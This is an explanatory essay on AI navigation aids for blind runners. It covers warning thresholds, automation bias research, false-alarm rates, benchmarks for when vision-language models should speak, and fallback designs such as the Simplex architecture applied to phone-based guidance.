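Stopping can itself be dangerous. A cyclist riding at five metres a second, five metres behind the runner, has 2.9 seconds to steer round if the runner keeps going, but 1.5 seconds if the runner brakes at two metres per second squared. A false "stop" halfway across a road leaves the runner standing in a traffic lane. In a race, it could cause a collision with the runners behind.

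In these places, "stop" may need as much certainty as "move left". If stopping is risky even when the hazard ahead is real, a correct warning helps less and the threshold rises further. The phone may not recognize such a place, because its forward-facing camera can't detect a cyclist coming from behind. An app that treats "stop" as harmless everywhere will therefore sometimes use too low a threshold.

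Even a harmless alert can slow people down. *The Cost of Knowing* (Skovfoged, Schiller Rasmussen and colleagues, 2022) reports that obstacle alerts reduced the walking speed of people using white canes fitted with sensors. Slowing down is useful near a real hazard, but an app that repeatedly slows a runner on a clear path defeats the purpose of the run.

### How people respond to wrong and missing advice

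The size of *H* depends partly on whether people follow wrong advice. Psychologists call the tendency to do so automation bias. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the automated aid didn't report it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured the effects of both wrong instructions and silence. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target in a simple flight simulator while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that reported events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six, and it also gave six prompts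 that the gauges or map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the aid's wrong prompts | 65% | No prompts |
| Missed events that the aid didn't report | 41% | 3% |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Wrong prompts led to more mistakes than missing ones, which supports choosing silence over a wrong instruction. But once students had the aid, each missing prompt lowered the share of right responses by about 38 percentage points, while each correct prompt raised it by about 13. The students with the aid still did better overall because it was right much more often than it was wrong or silent.

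Too much trust in the aid doesn't fully explain this, because the students on average thought its prompts were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more mistakes of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, the researchers told some participants that they must verify every prompt, and added the word "Verify" to the prompts that half of the participants saw. Neither measure reduced commission errors, and neither did working in pairs. Explaining automation bias to participants cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. An app's warning to "always check your surroundings" would therefore probably do little for a runner, even one who had a way to check.

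Training and experience don't remove the bias either. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false message about an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although five other indicators could have shown them there was no fire. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a more recent example from medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These specialists could look at the evidence themselves, which a blind runner can't do.

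Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice more directly. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. An automated aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then failed without warning. For one group the advice disappeared, and for another it was wrong. A control group had no aid. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

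This supports the case for silence, but a missing diagnosis is easier to notice than a missing warning. Someone who expects a diagnosis and doesn't get one can start working the problem out, while a runner who gets no warning hears the same thing as a runner on a clear path. The missing advice in this experiment was therefore more like a phone announcing that it can't guide the runner than a phone failing to warn of an obstacle. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its confidence is low, which would also make its silence easier to interpret.

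### How a small error rate produces many false alarms

The threshold applies to one decision, but a phone makes thousands in a run. At 15 checks a second for 30 minutes, it makes 27,000 decisions. If it wrongly detects a hazard in 0.1% of them, it gives 27 false alarms, about one every 67 seconds.

Suppose the runner meets five real hazards in that time and the phone detects all of them. It gives 32 alarms, of which five are real. An alarm therefore has a 16% chance of being right, even though the phone is right about a clear path 99.9% of the time. This 16% chance is below every threshold in the table above, including the one for "stop" on an empty path.

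For 75% of its alarms to be real, the phone could give at most 1.7 false alarms per run. That is one false alarm in about 16,000 checks, or an error rate of 0.006%. On a route with a single hazard, the error rate would have to be one-fifth of that.

This example treats every check as independent and every wrong check as a separate alarm. Under those assumptions, the app can easily prevent most false alarms by sounding an alarm only after three detections in a row. The chance of a false alarm starting at any given frame is then 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, and the runner would get one about every 37,000 runs.

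Real errors aren't independent, though, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If the 27 wrong checks came in groups of nine, the runner would hear three false alarms instead of 27, but the filter would remove none of them because each group would pass the three-frame test. Five of the eight alarms, or 63%, would then be real. That is high enough for "stop" on an empty path but too low for "move left" at its usual threshold. A developer has to measure how errors cluster on real runs, since the error rate per frame doesn't show it.

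Other safety systems have the same problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that engineers in safety-critical industries usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, because they want to miss as few dangerous events as possible. Most of the alarms turn out to be false, so operators respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

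### What false alarms do to the next warning

Song and Wolfe tested how much unreliability drivers will tolerate. In the first of two experiments, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and indicated as quickly as they could whether it was on the left or the right. Three beeps sounded at one of four times, from half a second before the hazard began to develop to a tenth of a second after. A fifth of the clips in this part of the test had no beeps.

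Beeps at any of these times made the drivers faster. The earliest beeps saved about 0.4 seconds compared with no beeps, but reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. When the beeps were missing, the drivers were no slower than in a separate round without any beeps.

The second experiment added false alarms by showing another 48 drivers clips of which only half contained a hazard. The system was right to beep or stay silent 80% of the time for some drivers and 50% for others. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards more quickly or more accurately. Each driver heard at least 20 false alarms, and Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number in a session before they ignore the warnings. The runner in the example above would hear 27 false alarms in half an hour.

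False alarms may not be the whole explanation. The second experiment also had fewer hazards, and the drivers found 93% of them, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which warnings helped drivers brake sooner despite a false-alarm rate above 20%.

One false alarm can slow people's response to the next real one, at least for a while. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 drivers in a simulator three alerts each, spoken or visual, that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind. One of the three was false. Drivers whose first alert was true held up the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds. Those whose first alert was false held it up by 8.5 seconds when the next, true alert came. By the final alert, the gap had almost disappeared, with delays of 3.6 and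 4.0 seconds.

A correct warning can therefore repair much of the damage. A runner would get fewer of these, since the example has more than five false alarms for each correct warning.

The threshold rule should count this damage too. Suppose each false "stop" makes the runner 20 percentage points less likely to obey the next real one. A useful "stop" is worth 1 on the table's scale, so this adds 0.2 to the harm of a false "stop", raising it from 0.25 to 0.45. The threshold then rises from 20% to 31%.

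Raising the threshold causes more misses, which affect people differently from false alarms. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani's slides on the same project list versions of the aid that were 100% and 70% reliable, including one whose errors were mostly false alarms and one whose errors were mostly misses. People complied less with the aid that gave false alarms and relied less on the aid that missed collisions. Their trust fell by a similar amount with both.

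A drone operator who relies less on the AI can watch the screen more closely, but a blind runner can only slow down, find a guide or stop using the app. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites a survey in which some visually impaired people said they would put a navigation aid away after an error, without working out whether the aid was at fault. Adjusting the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better model or an easier route.

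### From simulators to blind runners

Most of these experiments tested sighted people who faced no physical danger. Some of the results probably apply to blind runners, and others could be misleading.

Blind runners probably also tend to follow wrong advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a runner on a busy path. But the runner's reason for following wrong advice could differ. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and didn't use them properly, while a blind runner may have nothing to compare an instruction with. Explaining automation bias helped the students, but it might not help the runner.

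The finding that misses do little harm is much less likely to apply to blind people. Song and Wolfe's drivers could see the road, so they found the hazard whether or not they heard beeps. A blind runner who gets no warning of a parked bicycle may have no other sign that it is there. Studies of sighted drivers will therefore tend to underestimate how much a missed warning harms blind people.

It is also unclear how quickly false alarms would make a blind runner stop following the phone's instructions. Drivers tolerate an alarm better when they can see a plausible reason for it, such as a pedestrian who steps towards the road and then back. A blind runner may not be able to tell that alarm from one caused by a shadow. But a runner who stops for a bicycle that isn't there might never learn of the mistake, and so might keep trusting a phone that is often wrong.

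Wiczorek and Meyer's results suggest that this lack of feedback matters. Their 80 participants sorted products with an automated aid, and those with a highly accurate aid followed it less than they should have. They followed it more when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. But participants also followed an aid whose judgement was worse than their own, even with feedback.

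The error rates in the experiments were also very high. Yamani's slides call rates of about 30% unrealistic, and Song and Wolfe showed drivers far more hazards in an hour than anyone meets on a road. People may respond differently to a phone that makes one serious mistake a month.

Blindfolding sighted volunteers isn't a reliable substitute for testing blind people, and *Evaluation of Haptic and Audio Feedback in Short Range Navigation Tasks* argues against relying only on blindfolded participants. In *A novel, wearable, electronic visual aid*, sighted people wearing goggles that restricted their vision made fewer errors in a maze with the aid, and visually impaired people with a measurable field of vision generally did too. Those without a measurable field of vision tended to make more errors, yet confidence rose among the visually impaired participants overall. Making more errors while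 feeling more confident could be dangerous for a runner.

The wristband trial is the closest of these studies to real use, because it tested blind and visually impaired people in their daily lives. However, they were walking and had other protection. Shaw reports in *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired* that 28 of the 31 used a cane and three used a guide dog. The wristbands indicated where the danger was and let the wearer decide what to do. The trial therefore supports warning people about hazards, but it didn't test how a wrong "move left" would affect someone who is running.

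## Choosing when to speak and in what form

After a phone detects a hazard, it must still determine when to warn the user and whether to use a beep, a word or a sentence. A warning may be redundant if a runner heard the same one two seconds ago, or may drown out traffic if the runner is listening for cars at a kerb. Most vision-language models are trained on questions and answers, so they produce an answer whenever an app prompts them. A model that guides someone must also be able to stay silent, and it needs training examples of when silence is right.

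### Training a model to stay quiet

*Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar, 2026) introduces TIMELI, a benchmark for deciding when to speak and what to say, in which a model guides a blind pedestrian through city streets. At each step the model receives the camera picture, the next point on the route, a rough command such as "turn left", and the last few instructions with how long ago each was given. It then outputs an instruction or the word "None".

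To find out what good guidance is like, the researchers watched mobility guides direct ten blind people over video calls. The guides gave short, frequent cues, confirmed when the path was clear and avoided giving distances in numbers. Mobility guides also normally stay silent while a blind person crosses a road, because the person needs to hear the traffic.

The researchers turned these habits into rules and applied them to about 67,000 short videos from a driving simulator. The rules call for an instruction when the walker has to turn or an obstacle appears, but drop repeated warnings about the same obstacle unless it is within a metre. The rules made "None" the correct output for 79.1% of the videos, so that figure doesn't measure how much silence blind people want.

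At crossings, the phone gives any warning before the person enters the road, with a phrase such as "You are entering the junction", and speaks again to announce the far side. The silence in between is less ambiguous because the person knows why the phone has gone quiet.

Kuribayashi and colleagues made two main changes to the training. First, the model has to output a reason before each instruction, chosen from eight labels such as "obstacle in front", "direction change" and "remain silent in junction". The user hears only the instruction. Second, a small separate classifier uses the picture and the times of recent instructions to output yes or no. If it outputs no, the app can skip writing an instruction, which saves time and computing.

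Accuracy is a poor way to score the timing, since a model that never spoke would be right 79.1% of the time. The researchers instead used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's instructions that came at the right time with the share of needed instructions it gave. The score ranges from 0 for a silent model to 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Simulated streets | Real video |
|---|---|---|
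| GPT-4o, shown video | 0.042 | |
| GPT-4o, shown single images | 0.451 | |
| LLaVA-1.6, before extra training | 0.575 | |
| LLaVA-1.6, trained on TIMELI | 0.572 | |
| The same, with reasons, past instructions and route plan | 0.776 | 0.732 |
| The same, with the timing classifier as well | 0.792 | 0.672 |

Training on thousands of examples did not improve LLaVA's timing until the researchers added the reasons, the past instructions and the plan. The timing classifier improved timing slightly in the simulator but worsened it on real video, so it may have learned something specific to the simulator.

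The researchers also let the models steer a simulated pedestrian along 12 routes. The best model succeeded 50% of the time and had a collision about every 100 seconds. TinyLLaVA did nearly as well, with a 47% success rate and slightly fewer collisions, although its timing score was only 0.254. Timing scores therefore don't reliably predict how well a model guides. The simulated pedestrian doesn't need to listen for cars, so a model that talks throughout a crossing does it no harm.

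The simulator also doesn't play the speech, so it doesn't show that the phone could be talking almost all the time. The instructions average 11.6 words, which take about 4.5 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If each sample stands for one second of walking, the rules start no new instruction in 79% of seconds, but the 12 or 13 instructions they produce each minute would still take about 56 seconds to say.

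These models are old. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.6 both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What newer models do

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 530 videos, totaling about 44 hours, that visually impaired people had shared online. It also used 231 staged videos, mainly to test step-by-step help with tasks. For each hazard or useful landmark, annotators marked the period when a warning would help. A model earned points for speaking during that period, and more points if its words matched the annotators' description.

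GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 21.9 out of 100 on giving these unprompted warnings, compared with 62.9 on answering users' questions. The test gave it one frame at a time, which makes gradual drift hard to detect.

Finding the right moment to speak was a large part of the difficulty. The open-weight model InternVL3.5-8B scored 18.5 when it had to choose the moment itself, and 43.9 on a sample of cases in which the researchers gave it the frames just before the right moment.

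Constant talking doesn't solve this. LiveCC, a model trained to comment on video, spoke during 75.8% of the marked periods but scored only 3.1, because it mostly described whatever was in view. The scoring doesn't penalize warnings outside those periods, so it understates how tiring such a model would be to listen to.

The open models were slow too. On a data-centre graphics card, one took 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames and another took 15.5. A runner would cover 15 metres during the first delay and 51 metres during the second. Using eight frames instead of 32 made little difference to the quality of the warnings, so a developer could cut much of the delay that way.

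In *JoyAI-VL-Interaction*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion weights to choose every second whether to stay silent, speak, or pass a hard question to a larger model. The smaller model keeps watching while it waits for the answer.

A model watching video should stay silent most of the time, so ordinary training pushes it towards never speaking. To offset this, the researchers weighted the start of a reply at 1.5 times the normal level in training and each repeated second of silence at 0.4 times. A mistake about when to start speaking therefore counted almost four times as much as a mistake in the middle of a silence. A later stage of training rewarded timing and content separately, so that good wording couldn't mask bad timing.

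They compared the model with four others on a 75-item test of live video:

| System | Speaking when needed (out of 100) | Staying silent when needed (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 29.1 | 55.1 |
| MOSS-VL-Realtime | 22.7 | 59.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 17.3 | 91.8 |
| Mage-VL | 15.5 | 81.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 11.8 | 80.6 |

The model that scored highest on speaking up also scored lowest on staying silent. Yao and colleagues fairly point out that the other models score high on silence because they rarely speak at all. But 29 out of 100 is still a low score for a system someone would rely on for warnings.

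Human raters were more favourable, preferring the model to the video-call assistants in the Doubao and Gemini apps in all ten monitoring cases. The comparison favours the model, however, because Doubao's assistant checks the video only every few seconds and Gemini's responds only when asked a question. In a demonstration for blind users, the model warned of chairs, table corners and cables on the way through an office.

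If the model produces a new sentence while the last one is still playing, the speech software around it shows the new one only as text. This would be dangerous for a runner. If a pedestrian stepped out while the phone was saying "parked bicycle ahead, pass on the left," the word "stop" would appear only on a screen at the runner's waist. A guidance app needs to let an urgent warning interrupt whatever is playing.

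### Shorter warnings, and fewer of them

A smaller model can save computation by checking for danger before it writes anything. *Less Redundancy* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes WalkVLM-LR, a walking assistant with two billion weights that works this way. A small network rates the danger on three levels, using the current encoded picture and the three before it. The language model runs only if the danger is high. On a phone, this would save battery and reduce heat. But if the small network misses a hazard, the language model doesn't run and so can't catch it.

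WalkVLM-LR scored 0.670 on its developers' measure of whether a model speaks at the right times, compared with 0.430 for GPT-4o and 0.505 for an earlier version of the assistant. On difficult scenes, including some at night, it scored 0.663.

Li and colleagues also trained the model to be brief, with a reward that shrinks as the length *L* of a warning moves away from an ideal length *L*₀:

reward = maximum − ((*L* − *L*₀) / *L*₀)²

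If the ideal length is ten words, the reward drops by 0.04 for a 12-word warning and by 1 for a 20-word one. Removing this reward lowered the model's score for fluency and conciseness from 0.776 to 0.469.

An app for runners, though, would need an ideal length that depends on the time left before the hazard. If the ideal stayed at ten words, the one-word warning "stop" would lose 0.81, even when there is no time for anything longer.

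Seven volunteers who compared the models' outputs on videos, but did not rely on WalkVLM-LR to walk, found it the most informative and accurate, and much less repetitive than the others.

### Waiting for evidence instead of the clock

A model can score well on timing without using the video. Chen (2026) showed this in *Speak When You See It* with assistants that watch someone cook and comment when a step is finished or has gone wrong. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On one benchmark, the rule scored 0.373 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. It was useless at confirming finished steps on time, but other rules that ignored the video did better at that, and no published system beat the whole set of rules on both measures.

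The rule works because the benchmark accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the right time, and many mistakes happen at predictable points in a step. A runner covers 50 metres in 15 seconds, so a test of guidance for runners would need a much tighter limit.

To make a model depend on what it sees, Chen trained it on pairs of moments from the same recording. The same amount of time had passed since the step began in both moments, but the step was finished in only one. Other pairs differed in whether there was a mistake. Elapsed time can't distinguish the two moments in a pair, so the model has to use the pictures.

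Adding the contrasting examples cut the share of checks that raised a false alarm from 18% to 7%. When Chen replaced each test video with a different one, the share of steps the model confirmed on time fell from 41% to 13%, as it should if the model uses the video. The model stayed silent when the frames were black.

The model still misses most mistakes, catching 18% of them on the benchmark it hadn't trained on. Versions without the contrasting examples had a better overall score for mistakes. The method therefore reduces unnecessary interruptions but doesn't make the model much better at detecting mistakes.

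Nobody has tried this on running. A developer could pair two moments that each come five seconds after the last warning, one with a bollard ahead and one with a clear path. A model trained on such pairs couldn't learn to speak just because it had been quiet for a while. TIMELI would suit this test because its models receive the times of their recent instructions.

### Sounds, words and sentences

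Once the app decides to speak, the form of the warning affects how soon the runner can act and what else they can hear.

| | Continuous sound cues | Single words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest; about 0.9 s to respond | About 1.4 s to respond | Several seconds if the key word comes last |
| Precision | Can show small, changing corrections, but can't name a hazard | Give an action, but not how far to turn | Can name the hazard and the way round it |
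| Masking of traffic noise | Short gaps in hearing, but many of them | Short and occasional | Several seconds at a time |
| Training needed | The runner must learn the code | Very little | Very little |

The response times come from Ohn-Bar and colleagues' blind walkers, and runners may differ.

Sound cues suit steering because most corrections are slight. A word such as "left" doesn't indicate how far the runner should turn. Clock directions are finer, but each hour covers 30 degrees, so a ten-degree correction falls between twelve and one o'clock. A tone can get steadily quieter as the runner comes back on course.

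However, runners have to learn what a tone means before they can use it. Project Guideline's sounds reversed their meaning between versions, which couldn't happen by accident with the word "left".

How much a sound masks other sounds depends on how long it lasts as well as how loud it is. A 0.1-second beep repeated every second leaves the runner free to listen 90% of the time. A four-second sentence leaves no gap, and a cyclist at five metres a second covers 20 metres while it plays. Open-ear headphones let traffic noise in, but the runner still has to pick it out from the speech.

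Speech and sound also work together. *NaviNote* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined spoken directions with an audio compass to help blind and low-vision people find a spot in a public square. Of 16 people, 14 succeeded, compared with six using a baseline system. Better positioning may explain much of the improvement, because the researchers had scanned the square in advance, which let NaviNote locate the phone to within a metre.

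### Testing beeps on blind walkers

The most direct evidence for sound cues comes from Mobilio, the Harvard app that steers walkers with beeps. According to Harvard SEAS, the app measures how closely each person follows the beeps and adjusts the pitch patterns to suit that person. This could help with the large differences in how people respond to instructions.

The Harvard engineers recruited 14 people from a centre for the blind in Massachusetts. Each used a white cane to complete an outdoor route and an indoor obstacle course twice, once with Mobilio and once with Google Maps. With Mobilio, they finished the outdoor route about 13% faster and touched about 41% fewer obstacles indoors. The app guided people to the destination about as reliably as a human guide.

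The test can't show that beeps are better than speech, because Mobilio also detects obstacles and keeps people on the pavement, which Google Maps doesn't do. Some of the improvement must come from what Mobilio detects. Separating the effect of detection from the effect of beeps would require testing a version of Mobilio that detects the same things but announces them in words.

It was also a test of walking with a cane. The cane could find whatever the app missed, and a walker has more time than a runner to work out what a beep means. The results make sound cues a sensible choice for a running app, but they don't show how many collisions such an app would prevent.

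### What blind people ask for

Blind people who use these systems say that speed matters. In the interviews for *Sighted by Default*, ten of the 15 participants said that delays could lead to failure or injury when their surroundings were changing. One wanted warnings about obstacles to be accurate "to half a second". A runner covers 1.7 metres in that time.

The cloud assistant that the same researchers built was much slower. In tests with nine blind and low-vision people, it took a median of 2.8 seconds to reply, and the slowest 1% of replies took at least 14.2 seconds. A runner would cover 9 metres in 2.8 seconds and 47 metres in 14.2. The researchers don't claim that the assistant can help people avoid obstacles at short notice.

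Short replies helped even at walking pace. On a crowded indoor route, the assistant used 29 words on average and people finished in 96 seconds. Without its rules for keeping replies short, it used 47 words and they took 132 seconds. One participant said of a more talkative competing assistant, "I just need to know: left or right?"

The people interviewed wanted audio that leaves their ears open. They also wanted speech for complicated guidance but thought vibration was enough for simple notices, so a vibrating wristband could give some warnings without covering traffic noise.

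People differ on how much they want to hear. Zheng and colleagues surveyed five visually impaired people, most of whom wanted automatic announcements only for important objects. The guides in the TIMELI study, however, gave frequent cues and confirmed that the path was clear. This difference may depend partly on the surroundings, since the guides' cues were most useful in complicated ones. An app could let runners choose how much routine information they get, but that setting shouldn't turn off stop warnings.

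### One bicycle, three warnings

Suppose a parked bicycle blocks the right side of the path, and a runner moving at 3.3 metres a second must move one metre left to pass it. The runner needs 0.89 seconds to move that far after turning by 20 degrees. As before, the phone takes 0.22 seconds, and the runner takes 1.43 seconds to respond to a word or 0.87 seconds to respond to a tone. In the sentence below, 2.27 seconds pass before the word "left" begins.

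| Warning | Time before the runner starts to turn | Time needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| "Parked bicycle ahead, pass on the left" | 3.92 s | 4.81 s |
| "Left" | 1.65 s | 2.54 s |
| A steering tone | 1.09 s | 1.98 s |

With five seconds or more, the sentence is best because the runner learns what is ahead and can slow down. A steering tone can follow it to show how far to move. Between 2.5 and five seconds, the app should use one word. If its confidence that the left side is clear is too low, the word should be "stop", which needs about the same time.

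When 2.0 to 2.5 seconds remain before a collision, only a tone is fast enough to help the runner avoid the bicycle. With less time than that, the runner will probably hit it, but a distinct stop tone can still reduce the harm. With 1.5 seconds left, a runner who brakes on hearing the tone hits the bicycle at about 2.3 metres a second instead of 3.3. With less than 1.1 seconds left, the runner has no time to react.

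The sentence also requires the phone to recognise the bicycle from 16 metres away. At that distance, a bicycle is about 17 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, and a bollard is one or two. For small hazards, the runner will usually get a word or a tone, because the phone won't detect them early enough to say more.

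## Preparing for the moment the system fails

Even a well-timed warning depends on the phone working. If a sleeve slips over the lens, the phone can't detect a bicycle, however good its model is. It can still help by detecting the fault and telling the runner to stop.

The time the phone has to detect a failure and warn the user depends on how much clear path the last good picture showed. With ten metres, it has 0.78 seconds, the same as for the parked bicycle. The sound takes 0.10 seconds to reach the ear, which leaves the phone 0.68 seconds to detect the failure. With fifteen metres, it has 2.2 seconds.

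Losing the steering cues can be more urgent. Suppose the runner is in the middle of a ten-foot path and heading ten degrees off course. The runner drifts 82 cm sideways while reacting to "stop" and another 47 cm while braking. That leaves 23 cm before the edge, so the phone has about 0.3 seconds to detect the failure, or four frames at 15 frames a second.

### What the phone can detect about itself

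The times here are rough estimates for an app that processes 15 frames a second:

| Failure | What the app can check | Time to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Whether three frames in a row are almost uniform | 0.2 s |
| Blurred picture | Whether several frames in a row lack sharp edges | 0.3 s or more, since running blurs some frames anyway |
| Late frame | The age of the newest result | As soon as it passes a limit, such as 0.15 s |
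| Overheated chip | Temperature, and the time each frame takes | Often minutes ahead |
| App closed by the phone | Nothing, because the check closes too | Never, without a second device |
| Lost headphones | The Bluetooth connection | Possibly seconds; never if they slip off but stay connected |
| Unfamiliar scene | Low confidence, or results that don't fit the phone's movement | Possibly never |

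*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two software checks that would cover several of these failures. A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at regular intervals while it is working, so a missing heartbeat reveals a crash or a freeze. A reasonableness check rejects values outside a plausible range. Our runner moves 22 cm between frames, so if the line appears to jump two metres sideways in that time, the app should reject the new position.

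Overheating gives more warning than other causes of failure. Ehsani and colleagues logged battery temperature every tenth of a second with an ordinary app on an unmodified phone. But a battery warms more slowly than a chip, so an increase in the time taken to process each frame may be a better sign of thermal throttling. They also had to keep the screen on during their tests, because Android slows the processor when the screen is off. A blind runner doesn't need the screen on, but turning it off could delay the processing of frames.

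Failures caused by unfamiliar scenes are the hardest to detect because nothing has broken. Project Guideline's model originally struggled to find the line among piles of fallen leaves, and Yang reports that the engineers corrected this with extra computer-generated pictures. They could do that because they had found the problem in testing. During a run, the model would have labelled the leaves as usual, with no sign that anything was wrong.

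### A simple component behind a complex one

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem because their most capable software can be too complex to verify. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution called the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple, well-tested controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second.

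Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. Sha's group let people upload their own programs over the web to balance a real pendulum. If a program had a bug, the system took back control before the pendulum fell.

A simple backup can be worth more than extra copies of the complex component. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* consider a component that fails once in ten years on average, and a backup with a tenth of its complexity. In Sha's model, the backup fails a tenth as often. This gives the following chances that the system still works:

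| Design | After 1 year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One complex component | 90% | 22% |
| Three copies, of which two must work | 97% | 13% |
| One complex component with a simple backup | 99.9% | 89% |

After 15 years, three copies are less reliable than one because the design needs two working copies, and each has probably failed by then. The calculation assumes that components fail independently and that the switch always works. Neither assumption is safe on a phone, where one smear on the lens can affect every model.

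*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checking the controllers' commands during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance, so the backup doesn't have to be simple enough to verify. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands. This is useful for guidance because a segmentation model is a neural network that nobody can fully verify. But the checks depend on data about where the aircraft are, and a phone gets most of its data about the path from the camera, which may have failed.

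### When the monitor must switch

The monitor has to act before something goes wrong. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it currently breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Foo compares waiting too long to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. If the car is two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes can stop it in time.

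The monitor also needs a margin for what happens between its checks. For a runner with a hazard at distance *d*, the state is recoverable at the next check only if

*d* ≥ *v* × (check interval + audio output + reaction) + *v*² / 2*a*

For the word "stop", this comes to 8.1 metres with a check every 0.1 seconds and 11.1 metres with a check every second. The slower monitor would be too late for a bicycle that comes into view at ten metres, even if the backup worked perfectly.

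The monitor has to be reliable as well as fast. At 15 checks a second, one false trigger per 10,000 checks would cause a needless "stop" about every 11 minutes. If the monitor shares a process with the guidance software, a crash can stop both. A smartwatch could avoid this by checking for a regular signal from the phone and vibrating when the signal stops. *RunPacer* (2025), which used an ordinary smartwatch to send vibrations between blind runners and their guides, found the hardware reliable in laboratory and early field tests.

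Deciding when to switch to the backup also requires knowing which situations it can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on safe switching, even for machines with known dynamics. In phone guidance, the backup includes a person, and the phone may lack data on how quickly that person reacts.

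No switching rule can make up for bad information from the sensors. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, notes that the architecture could not have kept the pendulum balanced with a faulty sensor. She also worked on a laboratory of small cars that sometimes collided because a camera system misidentified them. Her version of the camera system identified the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and reported a confidence level for each car's location. When the location was too uncertain, other software stopped the car.

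After a "stop", the system also needs a rule for starting again. If it resumes as soon as one frame looks normal, a flickering fault could make it alternate between "stop" and steering. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, which stay with the backup until they meet a separate release condition. Project Guideline worked this way. According to the notes published with its code, the app went back to its start-up sequence after losing track of the runner's position, and had to find the line again before guiding anyone.

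### The Running Guide agent's two paths

Google announced the Running Guide agent, Project Guideline's successor, in May 2026. The runner wears a Pixel 10 Pro phone on the chest. A segmentation model running offline steers the runner with directional ticks and gives "STOP" alerts. Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model that accepts images and text, interprets selected frames on the same phone. The app then speaks short alerts at three levels: DANGER when the runner must take evasive action at once, WARNING for nearby runners and obstacles, and NOTICE for bends ahead.

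This differs from the Simplex architecture because both paths work all the time, but it has a similar advantage. If Gemma slows down or crashes, the ticks can continue, so the runner loses the descriptions but keeps the steering. However, Google describes no simpler backup for the segmentation model. If that model fails, the best remaining response is probably a "STOP" from ordinary program code.

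It would matter a great deal which model detects which hazards, but the announcement doesn't explain what triggers "STOP". If the segmentation model recognises only the edges of the path, the DANGER alert for a bicycle depends on Gemma. Even models about half Gemma's size can take over a second to produce a first word from a detailed picture, so the alert could come too late.

The two paths may also disagree. Suppose the ticks direct the runner left while Gemma reports an obstacle on the left. The app shouldn't play both, because the runner would have to work out which to believe. Gemma's answer may describe an older frame, so the app should compare the ages of the two results and discard any that are too old. If both are recent and still conflict, telling the runner to stop is usually safer than choosing between them. Google hasn't published its rule for handling these conflicts.

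The app could tell the runner to stop whenever either path detects a hazard ahead. If each path missed 10% of hazards independently, together they would miss only 1%. But the runner would hear nearly all the false alarms from both. The paths also share a camera, so their misses aren't independent. If glare caused half of each path's misses and always made both miss the same hazards, together they would miss more than 5%.

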